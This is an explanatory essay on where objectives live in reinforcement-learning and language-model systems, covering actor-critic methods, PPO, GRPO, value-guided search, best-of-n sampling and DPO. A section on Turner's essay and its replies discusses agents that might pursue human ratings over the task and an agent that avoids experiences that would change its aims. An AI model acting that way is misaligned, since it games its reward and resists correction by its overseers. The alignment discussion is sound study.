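# Where the Objective Sits in Reinforcement-Learning and Language-Model Systems

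## What an objective is and where it can sit

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software by trial and error. A program tries actions, a rule assigns each outcome a score, and a learning procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and chess and to control robots. Chatbot developers use it late in making a language model, which is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time.

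An objective is any quantity used to score outcomes or actions, during training or afterwards. A system that learned under an objective doesn't necessarily keep pursuing it after training, though people often talk as if it must. Whether it does is partly an engineering question of whether any part of the running system still computes the score. In some systems no part does, while others use a learned score to choose every move.

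### The parts of a learning system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models from people's judgements, illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule that determines the action from the reading. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy switches the heater more or less at random. After many rounds of adjustment, it might settle on turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

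The thermostat's finished rule contains the number 70, but it doesn't contain the reward of 1, the two-degree band, or any step that calculates how much reward either action would earn. The reward function shaped the rule during training, when the learning procedure changes the policy. At run time, when the trained system acts, the thermostat reads a temperature and applies its rule. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards.

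Most tasks pay out over many steps, so learning procedures aim at the return, the sum of rewards from a point onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the effect. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more.

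A return can't be calculated until the rewards have come in, so a value function gives a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from an action in a state. (Lambert warns that papers in this field also use "value" for a moral principle, often without marking the difference. Here it always means the estimated return.) A critic is a value function that developers train alongside a policy to improve the policy's updates. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy selects the actions and the critic's estimates help determine the policy's next update.

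A reward function scores what happened, while a value function predicts that score. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the running time of a computer program as an example of something a reward function can score. Anyone can run the program and time it, though no formula gives the answer, because it depends on the hardware. Running time may be a bad choice of objective, but there is no separate "true reward" that it could get wrong. A value function's prediction of the running time can be badly wrong, especially in situations that were rare in training. The prediction also applies to one particular policy, so it goes out of date as the policy changes.

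This distinction is less clear for language models, because no simple measurement, such as a stopwatch reading, can show how good an answer about grief or tax law is. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers is better, collect many such comparisons, and train a reward model, a network that predicts how people or a grader would score an output. Training then uses the reward model's output as the reward. The network thus serves as the reward function, even though it is a fallible estimate of human judgement and Lambert calls it a proxy at best.

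Where a right answer exists, a system can instead use a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. The simplest version, in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), gives 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it doesn't. Another runs unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Matching is of little use outside training because it requires the correct answer, which a user asking a question usually doesn't have. Unit tests can also be used outside training, provided someone has written them.

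Reward models, verifiers and value functions are all called scorers when they rate candidate outputs or actions. Search means examining several possible continuations before choosing an action. Ranking one continuation above another requires a way to compare them, and a scorer often provides it.

### Four places for an objective

The thermostat's objective sat only in the training process. The same is true of a large neural policy if its developers deploy it without the reward function and the critic. The objective then explains how the weights got their values, but no part of the running system computes it.

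An objective can also sit in a scorer that the system consults at run time. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes such a design for computer-use agents that have to recover after causing harm. A language model proposes several recovery plans. A reward model trained on people's preferences between such plans scores each one, and the system selects the highest-scoring plan.

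The same reward model can serve in either arrangement. Lambert describes two procedures that both begin by drawing several answers to a prompt and scoring them all with a reward model. In rejection sampling, developers then train the language model further on the highest-scoring answers. The scores have then shaped the weights, so the reward model can be discarded. In best-of-n, the system gives the user the highest-scoring answer and leaves the language model unchanged, so it must run the reward model for every question. Lambert adds that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which devote extra computing to each answer.

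The objective can also sit in the input. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the goal along with its observation. Murphy writes such a policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given state s and goal g. In the basic case, training gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the state specified by g and 0 otherwise. The weights acquire skill at reaching specified goals, but the current goal comes from outside them, and whoever writes the input can change it from one minute to the next.

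Finally, something that works as an objective may sit in the policy's own weights. The thermostat's 70 is a slight example. If someone changes that number to 65, the room will settle near 65, even though the reward function rewarded 70 and is no longer in use. A large network might likewise have learned to estimate how good each outcome would be and to choose by that estimate. Or it might have learned a huge collection of responses that contains no target. Designers don't label these things, and a network with billions of weights has no line of code where a target could be found. An engineering diagram shows the policy as the same box whether or not it has an internal objective.

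One system can have objectives in several of these places at once. For example, a developer can train a chatbot against one reward model, let users state their goals in the prompt, and use a second reward model to select among the chatbot's draft replies.

For some designs, the question of where the objective sits has no clear answer. In Q-learning, a network predicts the return for each available action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest prediction. Jaeger and Geiger train an image classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Naming the right class earns a reward of 1 and naming a wrong one earns 0, and each of the network's ten outputs predicts the reward for naming one class. The network classified 95.4% of the validation images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the same kind of network trained with the conventional loss.

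Both networks take in a picture, output ten numbers and name the class with the largest. By specification, the first uses a value function every time it acts and the second is an ordinary classifier, but they estimate the same thing, because the expected reward for naming a class is the probability that the class is right. In a one-step task with a yes-or-no reward, "a policy" and "a scorer plus a rule to take the maximum" are mostly different descriptions of the same thing. The distinction becomes substantive when the scorer is a separate part that someone could remove or replace.

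### Two tests

That suggests two tests for locating an objective. An experimenter can delete a component and see whether behaviour changes, or alter the scores it gives or the goal it states and see whether behaviour changes to match. Both tests must hold the policy's weights fixed. Retraining on a changed reward function would alter almost any system's behaviour, so it wouldn't show what the system was using at run time.

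The delete test is the cruder of the two, and it can mislead in either direction. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) studies agents whose policy and critic share one network with two sets of outputs, one for action probabilities and one for the value estimate. Removing the value output leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Removing layers that both outputs use would wreck the policy, but because the policy itself depends on those layers, the damage wouldn't show that the agent was choosing actions by its value estimate. The test can also miss a scorer that is used in every decision, if the policy alone would have made the same choices in the situations the experimenter tried.

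Altering a component gives better evidence than removing it, because a system that has lost something it needs will tend to fail in no particular direction. If you raise the score the component gives to an outcome the system used to pass over, and the system starts choosing that outcome, the component is functioning as an objective. The test can still miss an objective, because a scorer can choose only among the candidates that reach it.

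Applying either test to separable parts does not reveal what the weights compute. If a policy behaves the same without its critic, it was not using the critic, but it could still be using an estimate that it computes internally.

### Three doors

Suppose an agent has to choose among doors A, B and C. During training, the reward is 1 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. After training, someone changes the prize behind C to one worth 9.

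A bare policy that has learned to go to B still goes there, because the 9 can't affect it without retraining. Deleting the critic, deleting the reward function, or writing a 9 into the reward function makes no difference, because nothing uses the reward function any more. Retraining will move the agent to C only if it tries C often enough under the new conditions to collect the new prize.

A goal-conditioned policy goes to whichever door its instruction names. If the instruction changes from "B" to "C", the policy immediately goes to C with the same weights. The new prize alone doesn't change its behavior here either. A person or another program has to find out about the 9 and rewrite the instruction, so that person or program compares the prizes.

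Now take a system in which a policy makes proposals and a scorer picks among them. It draws 8 proposals independently and takes the one with the highest score. Say that each draw comes out as B with probability 0.85, C with 0.1 and A with 0.05, and that the scorer has the new figure of 9 for C. The system picks C whenever C turns up at least once, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

or about 57%. The rest of the time it settles for the best door it was offered, which is almost always B. Delete the scorer and act on a single proposal, and C's share falls to 10%. Restore the scorer with the old figure of 3 for C, and the system goes to B practically every time. So both tests find the objective in the scorer.

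The tests give a much less clear result under the old prizes. With C at 3, the full system nearly always picks B, and the policy alone picks it 85% of the time. If training had pushed the policy to propose B 99% of the time, removing the scorer would barely change the system's choices, even though the scorer would be as active as before. A delete test is most informative when the options the policy tends to propose differ from those the scorer ranks highest.

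The trained weights also limit what the scorer can achieve. It takes 29 draws for a 95% chance of finding C, and if the policy never generates C, the scorer can't select it however many draws are taken.

The calculation assumed that the scorer had the new prize of 9 for C. A scorer that checks the actual prize would pick up the change at once. But a learned value function only estimates the reward function, and if it learned its numbers when C's prize was 3, it will keep scoring C at 3 until someone updates it. Until then, the system will keep choosing B, even though it consults its scorer at every step. Consulting an objective at run time therefore makes a system responsive to its scores, which may be years out of date.

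Real systems are harder to analyse than doors, and different kinds of evidence answer different questions about them. An algorithm's specification shows which components remain when the system acts. Theory can show when training on an objective and consulting it at run time would produce the same behaviour, in which case researchers can't distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Experiments that remove, add or change a component apply the delete and alter tests directly, and they measure how much the component matters under the conditions tried. To learn whether anything like an objective has formed in the weights, researchers have to study the trained network itself. For commercial products that outsiders can't take apart, the main evidence is what developers disclose, which can show which components a company reports using.

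## What the algorithms keep after training

Published algorithms come with formulas, pseudocode and often working code, so anyone can check which parts are used to choose an action. In one large family of algorithms, a value function only helps to adjust the policy during training, and the finished policy runs without it. In another, the trained system uses the value function to choose its actions.

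### One actor-critic update

An actor-critic method trains a policy, which the literature calls the actor, alongside a critic. Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The critic has an estimate for each state, V(s) and V(s′), and the learning procedure combines them into an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error compares the return the critic predicted before the action with the reward that came plus the discounted return it predicts now. Say the reward is 0, γ is 0.9, V(s) is 3 and V(s′) is 5. Then

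δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5

The action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the procedure makes it likelier. It changes the policy's weights θ by

θ ← θ + α δ ∇log π(a | s, θ)

where α is a small step size and ∇log π(a | s, θ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of a fastest. Take a policy that stores one adjustable number for each of two actions, converts the numbers to probabilities with the standard softmax formula, and starts at 50% for each. A step size of 0.2 raises the probability of a to about 57%. If V(s′) had been 2, the error would have been −1.2 and the probability would have fallen to about 44%. The procedure also uses the error to correct the critic, moving V(s) from 3 towards 4.5.

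To act, the policy takes in s, computes the probability of each action and samples one. This calculation uses neither V nor r. With θ frozen, setting all the critic's estimates to zero would not change the policy's 57% probability of taking action a.

The critic can still affect the final policy. This step gave no reward, so the update came entirely from the critic's estimate that s′ was a good state. If the true value of s′ was only 3, the error should have been −0.3 and the action should have become slightly less likely. More training would probably correct the mistake, but if training stops first, the policy keeps it after the critic is discarded.

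A policy can also learn without a critic. REINFORCE, an older method, waits until an episode ends and uses the actual return in place of δ. These updates are noisy because one lucky episode makes every action the agent took in it more likely. Subtracting a critic's estimate from the return reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. The critic therefore makes learning faster and steadier, and it is no longer needed once training ends.

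### PPO and soft actor-critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that deals with a practical problem. A learner that reuses one batch of experience for several updates can change its policy so much that it ruins it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the new policy with the one that gathered the data by taking the ratio

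ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and then maximize the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

Here Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the critic predicted. A common method takes a weighted sum of the errors from that step onward, Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count.

The clip removes the incentive for large changes. With ε at 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6. Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, and a version with no clip or other restraint averaged −0.39. However, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that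 the clip limits the incentive to move the ratio but not the ratio itself.

PPO uses V to calculate Â and in the critic's own loss, which is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target. In the pseudocode, the line that interacts with the environment runs only the policy. The policy and critic in the robot experiments shared no weights, so the whole critic could have been deleted after training. When the two share layers, one combined loss trains both, so the critic's training helps shape the layers the policy relies on, even if the critic's output is never used again.

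Soft actor-critic, another common method for controlling robots, ties the policy more closely to its critics. OpenAI's tutorial *Soft Actor-Critic* describes training one policy and two critics, called Q-functions, at the same time. A Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates the value of taking action a in state s. For each state, training adjusts the policy so that its actions score highly on the lower of the two estimates. It also adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the policy's choices, which keeps the agent exploring.

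The finished agent doesn't need the Q-functions, even though they guide the policy's updates in detail during training. At test time, the policy produces its average action for the current state, without the random variation it used for exploring. OpenAI notes that removing this variation tends to improve performance.

The saved file still contains both Q-functions, but the trained agent does not consult them when it acts, which may not be clear from the file alone. An example in the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a popular code library, loads a trained soft actor-critic agent and runs it in a loop. The environment returns an observation and a reward at each step, but the loop passes only the observation to the function that picks the next action, and the reward goes unused. A developer could easily reattach the stored Q-functions to score actions, so the file includes components that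 the standard code does not run.

### PPO for language models

Developers applied PPO to language models by treating text as a sequence of actions. In the usual formulation, described in ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is generally given only at the end of the answer. Training typically involves four networks.

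| Network | Job during training | Runs when a user asks a question? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Critic | Estimates, at each token, the reward the answer will earn | Normally no |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | Normally no |
| Reference model | Gives the starting policy's probabilities for comparison | Normally no |

The reference model is there because a reward model can give high scores to strange text unlike anything it saw in its own training. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Actor Critic Methods* give the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score:

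adjusted reward = R − β log(p_RL / p_PT)

R is the reward model's score, p_RL is the probability of the answer under the policy being trained, and p_PT is its probability under the pretrained model. Suppose an answer scores 1.2 and the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the pretrained model. If β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 and the adjusted reward is 0.9.

None of this arithmetic happens when the finished model answers a question. The policy turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, the program picks one, and the cycle repeats. The table includes the word "normally" because developers can add steps that PPO doesn't require, such as using the reward model to choose among drafts. Researchers have also reused PPO critics to guide the choice of tokens.

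### Critics that could not run after deployment

Some critics use information that the deployed system will never have. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, had to play without seeing most of its opponent's forces. During training, its critic received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. A critic with information about a hidden army can assign a low value to a doomed attack as soon as it begins, so the policy learns from the mistake sooner. In a real match, the policy uses only its own observations.

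OpenAI used the same idea in 2018 to train a simulated robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. The policy received the fingertip positions, where the block was, and how far it had to turn. The critic also received the joint angles and the speeds of the joints and the block, which a simulator can provide exactly. OpenAI then ran the policy on a physical hand without the extra measurements.

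These are the clearest cases in the specifications. Developers could leave an ordinary critic running after training, but here the deployed system lacks the critic's inputs, so it can't compute the value estimates in the form that training used. It could still have learned a rougher estimate from the inputs it has.

### Training without a critic, and the critic's return

A critic for a language model is expensive, because it is often another large network. It also has a hard job, since it must predict from half an answer whether the whole will be right. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's:

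advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and a verifier scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no training signal.

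The group mean replaces V as the value estimate for the starting state, but it doesn't estimate the value of the states in between. Every token in an answer therefore receives the same advantage. If a wrong answer has forty correct lines and one incorrect line, the update penalizes all forty-one.

That weakness is a large part of the case for bringing critics back. *VAPO* argues that a good critic can trace success or failure to particular steps, and that its estimates are less noisy than final rewards alone. But good critics are hard to train. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which learned to score finished answers and gives misleading estimates for unfinished ones. The method for adding up errors also works poorly over long answers. With λ at its usual 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away reaches the current token with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the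 update depends almost entirely on the critic's own estimates.

According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier method, VC-PPO, supplied two of the repairs. It trains the critic in advance on the actual outcomes of answers from a fixed policy, and it sets λ to 1 when updating the critic so that the final reward arrives undiminished. *VAPO* adds a λ for the policy that rises with the length l of the answer:

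λ = 1 − 1/(c·l)

where c is a constant the developer chooses. With c at 0.05, for example, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000.

ByteDance tested VAPO on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Plain PPO scored 5 and VAPO scored 60.4, more than 10 points above DAPO, a critic-free method using the same base model. But VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which doesn't involve the critic, so the gap over DAPO can't be attributed to the critic alone.

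*VAPO*'s scores are better supported than its explanation for the gain. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the critic may still guide training mostly through nearby signals, rather than assigning precise credit to an early step for a success thousands of tokens later. A critic could improve training just by reducing noise.

Critics returned to published language-model research in 2025, when critic-free methods were already popular. In robotics, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* still presents PPO with a separate critic loss in 2026. Whether a method uses a critic matters less for where the objective sits than one might expect, because PPO, GRPO and VAPO differ in how they calculate the advantage, which is not used once the weights stop changing.

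### When the value function chooses

By contrast, DeepMind's DQN, which used Q-learning to play Atari games from screen images, has no policy separate from its estimates of return. It takes whichever joystick action has the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. If the estimates are 2.1 for left, 3.4 for fire and 3.3 for right, the program fires. Adding 0.2 to the estimate for right would make it go right, with no retraining.

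A robot arm can't use that method directly, because its possible movements form a continuous range and no network can list them all. Google's QT-Opt, a 2018 system for grasping objects, searches the range instead. It draws a batch of possible gripper movements and uses a Q-function to score each one given the camera image. It then draws a second batch concentrated around the best of the first and carries out the highest-scoring movement. The robot takes a new picture after each movement and repeats the search.

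QT-Opt and soft actor-critic both learn a Q-function over continuous actions. Soft actor-critic also trains a policy to produce actions with high Q-values, and can drop the Q-function after training. QT-Opt never trains such a policy, so it has to keep the Q-function and search for a high-value action each time it acts. The two systems may learn very similar action values, but their designers made different choices about whether to do the maximizing once, in training, or again at every step.

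An engineer can also add a value function to a policy that somebody else has trained. In 2024, Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues published value-guided policy steering, in which a general-purpose robot policy proposes several actions and a separately trained value function re-ranks them. They found that one value function could improve five robot policies without changing their weights.

If the value function were deleted, DQN would have no way to choose actions. QT-Opt could still generate random candidate movements but could not choose among them. The steered robot would still act, but without steering and probably somewhat more clumsily.

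All of these systems use a fallible prediction of return, not the reward itself. MuZero, a game-playing program, predicts both rewards and values for the moves it considers, but its reward predictions are also learned.

### Whether reward becomes the policy's target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more broadly that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that those computations needn't be about reward. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He therefore disagrees with the common assumption that a capable agent trained on reward will come to want reward, and will seize the means of producing it if it can.

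His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether an agent would rather get the reward without completing the task or complete the task without getting the reward. A reward optimizer reliably chooses the first.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button triggers these updates. That knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so would turn it into a robot that no longer picks up trash.

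Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything correlated with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but produced humans, who mostly want other things.

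He also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems. These guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the best policy for a reward function, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

Part of this follows from the update rule. In the actor-critic example, δ multiplied a change to the weights and was then discarded, and the algorithm included no instruction for the policy to value δ or r. But Turner's forecast that trained agents won't make reward their main aim concerns what the weights will come to contain, which can't be established from the update rule.

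Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the forecast in a comment on the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden gave the most practical version of this argument in the same discussion. When people supply the reward, an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which action they will rate highest. The task and the rating differ a little in nearly every situation, so there are many small opportunities for training to favour an agent that aims for the rating.

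Steve Byrnes mostly agreed with Turner but preferred the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. He pointed out that an agent might come to want task completion early, while task and reward still coincided, and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He also noted that other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. So the outcome depends on how early the agent's aims form, how often task and reward diverge, and what the agent can work out about its own training. Turner wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes things in ways he had not yet analysed. This is a sizeable gap, because so much reinforcement learning now starts from such models.

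Some of the disagreement is about words. Chris van Merwijk replied that he and his co-authors had relied on the same view of training in earlier work, and that calling reward an "objective" was a choice of terminology.

The slogan also fits planning agents poorly, because a system that predicts the return from each possible move and takes the move with the highest prediction is optimizing an estimate of reward every time it acts. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. Turner thereby concedes that planners optimize reward, although they pursue their predictions of it and will follow a wrong one.

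A subtler reply applies even to the methods in Turner's note. In this example, a machine has two levers, and the left one usually gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a tiny network with no input to pick a lever, and the network learns to pick left. If someone then freezes the weights and swaps the levers, the network keeps picking left, as Turner's account predicts, just like the bare policy that kept going to door B.

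A network with a memory can also be given the rewards it has received so far and trained on many games in which the levers sometimes swap. After training, with its weights frozen, such a network can change levers in response to a run of failures. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure on the old lever multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If the chance of a swap just before the run began was 1%, it rises to about 39% after three failures in a row and about 72% after four, so the best policy changes levers after the fourth. REINFORCE contains no planner and no model of the levers, but it can produce a network that behaves as though it were tracking these odds.

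Researchers call this meta-learning because training has produced a second procedure that learns within the network's memory. It shows that the simplicity of the training algorithm does not limit what the trained policy does.

It doesn't quite refute Turner, however, because his test is whether an agent would give up the task for the reward, and a lever machine has no task apart from the reward. The network also needs to receive its rewards as input at run time. A chatbot normally receives no reward score during a conversation, although a coding agent that runs unit tests on its own work receives something close to one.

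### What a specification leaves open

An algorithm's specification lists the modules that run and the inputs they receive. It shows that a PPO policy acts without its critic and that QT-Opt can't act sensibly without its Q-function. For a particular product, it shows only what the published algorithm requires, because the operator may have added a scorer.

The pseudocode and the command that returns an action don't show whether a trained policy estimates returns internally. Two developers could use the same PPO code and the same command with networks of the same design, and only one of the networks might end up estimating returns.

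## When training on an objective and consulting it at run time are equivalent

When developers train a language model with PPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model lets them derive a formula for the optimal probability distribution over answers. Training can move the model's weights towards that distribution. A system can also reach it at run time by leaving the reference model unchanged and using the reward to select among its answers.

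### The best policy under a KL penalty

The average of the penalty's logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over answers y from π of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt and the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

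average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the price of moving away from the reference. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the whole quantity becomes

−β × average of log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), gives a proper one:

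π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to maximize is now β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which reaches its maximum of zero only when π matches π*, so π* is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence.

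Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the bad one with probability 0.8 and the good one with probability 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The bad answer's weight stays at 0.8, because exp(0) is 1. The good answer's weight becomes 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48. The two weights sum to 2.28, so the optimal policy gives the good answer with probability 1.48/2.28, or about 0.65.

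The best policy still gives a bad answer 35% of the time because reducing that share further would add more penalty than reward. A policy that always gave the good answer would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.805. Its net score would be 0.195, slightly less than the 0.2 the reference model scores without training, while the optimum scores 0.41. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the optimal share of good answers from 65% to 93%.

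### Reaching the optimum by sampling

A system can produce the same 65% rate of good answers without changing any weights. It draws an answer from the reference model, scores it, and returns it if it is good. If the answer is bad, the system returns it with probability e⁻², about 0.135, and otherwise discards it and draws again. Each draw yields a good answer with probability 0.2 and an accepted bad one with probability 0.108, so good answers make up 0.2/0.308, or 65%, of the output. The system needs 3.2 draws on average to return an answer.

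This procedure is exact, but it can be too slow to use. If rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 0.05 and nearly every answer scores close to 0, the system could need hundreds of millions of draws to return one answer. Building the optimal answer one token at a time is no easier. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that the correct probability for each token depends on a sum over every possible continuation. Practical systems therefore use approximations.

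Best-of-n is the simplest approximation. By the same arithmetic as for the three doors, it returns the good answer with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.59 for four draws and 0.67 for five, on either side of the optimum. For prompts with more answers, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula

probability of returning y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

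where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower, and no two answers have the same score.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. Earlier papers had stated this widely used formula as an equality. The example shows how loose the bound can be.

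| Method | Probability of the good answer | Actual KL from the reference | Best-of-n bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | does not apply |
| Best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-100 | almost 1 | 1.61 | 3.62 |

The actual divergence can't exceed log 5, or about 1.61, which is its value when the system always gives the good answer, but the bound keeps growing with n. The bound is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is common for long texts. It measures only how much selection has changed the distribution of answers, so it is the same for a bad scorer as for a good one.

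Another difference is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the optimal policy depends on their size. If the good answer's reward rose from 1 to 2, the optimal policy would give that answer 93% of the time, but best-of-4 would still give it 59% of the time.

Soft best-of-n takes the size of the rewards into account by picking among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). In the example, it returns the good answer about 45% of the time with four draws and 64% with a hundred. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its KL divergence from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-n with a randomly chosen n. In the example, it matches the 65% exactly when the number of draws averages about 5.1.

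Agents that take many steps need a more elaborate method, because scoring attempts only at the end wastes a lot of work. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs several attempts in parallel from a fixed language model. At chosen steps, a learned value function rates the unfinished attempts, and the system tends to drop those with low ratings and copy those with high ratings. If the value function were exact, the results would approach π* as the number of attempts grew without limit.

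Hwang and colleagues tested the method on SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. A small Qwen model steered through 25 attempts outscored the same model after GRPO training. This is limited evidence of equivalence because they took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper and scored their own method by its best attempt according to the benchmark's reward. Similar scores also don't show that two systems give similar answers. On a crafting task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.79 when steered through 15 attempts and 0.89 with plain best-of-15, possibly because the value function led the system to discard promising attempts.

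### Recovering a reward from a policy

The formula for π* also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example it is 0.5 × log(0.649/0.2) = 0.588 for the good answer and 0.5 × log(0.351/0.8) = −0.412 for the bad one. These differ by 1, as the original rewards do. The second term is 0.412, and adding it to both values restores the original rewards of 1 and 0.

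Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between them. The implicit reward can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt, but it can't rank answers to different prompts, such as one about tax and one about grief.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Like most reward-model training, their method (DPO) assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is σ(gap in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. They put the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score and minimized

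loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If people choose the good answer 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1. The policy then gives the good answer 65% of the time, the same figure as before.

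In theory, then, PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy, but in practice they produced different policies. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, with a classifier supplying the true reward. At every KL divergence they measured, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO can't have reached the optimum in those runs, because no policy can earn more reward than the optimal one at the same divergence.

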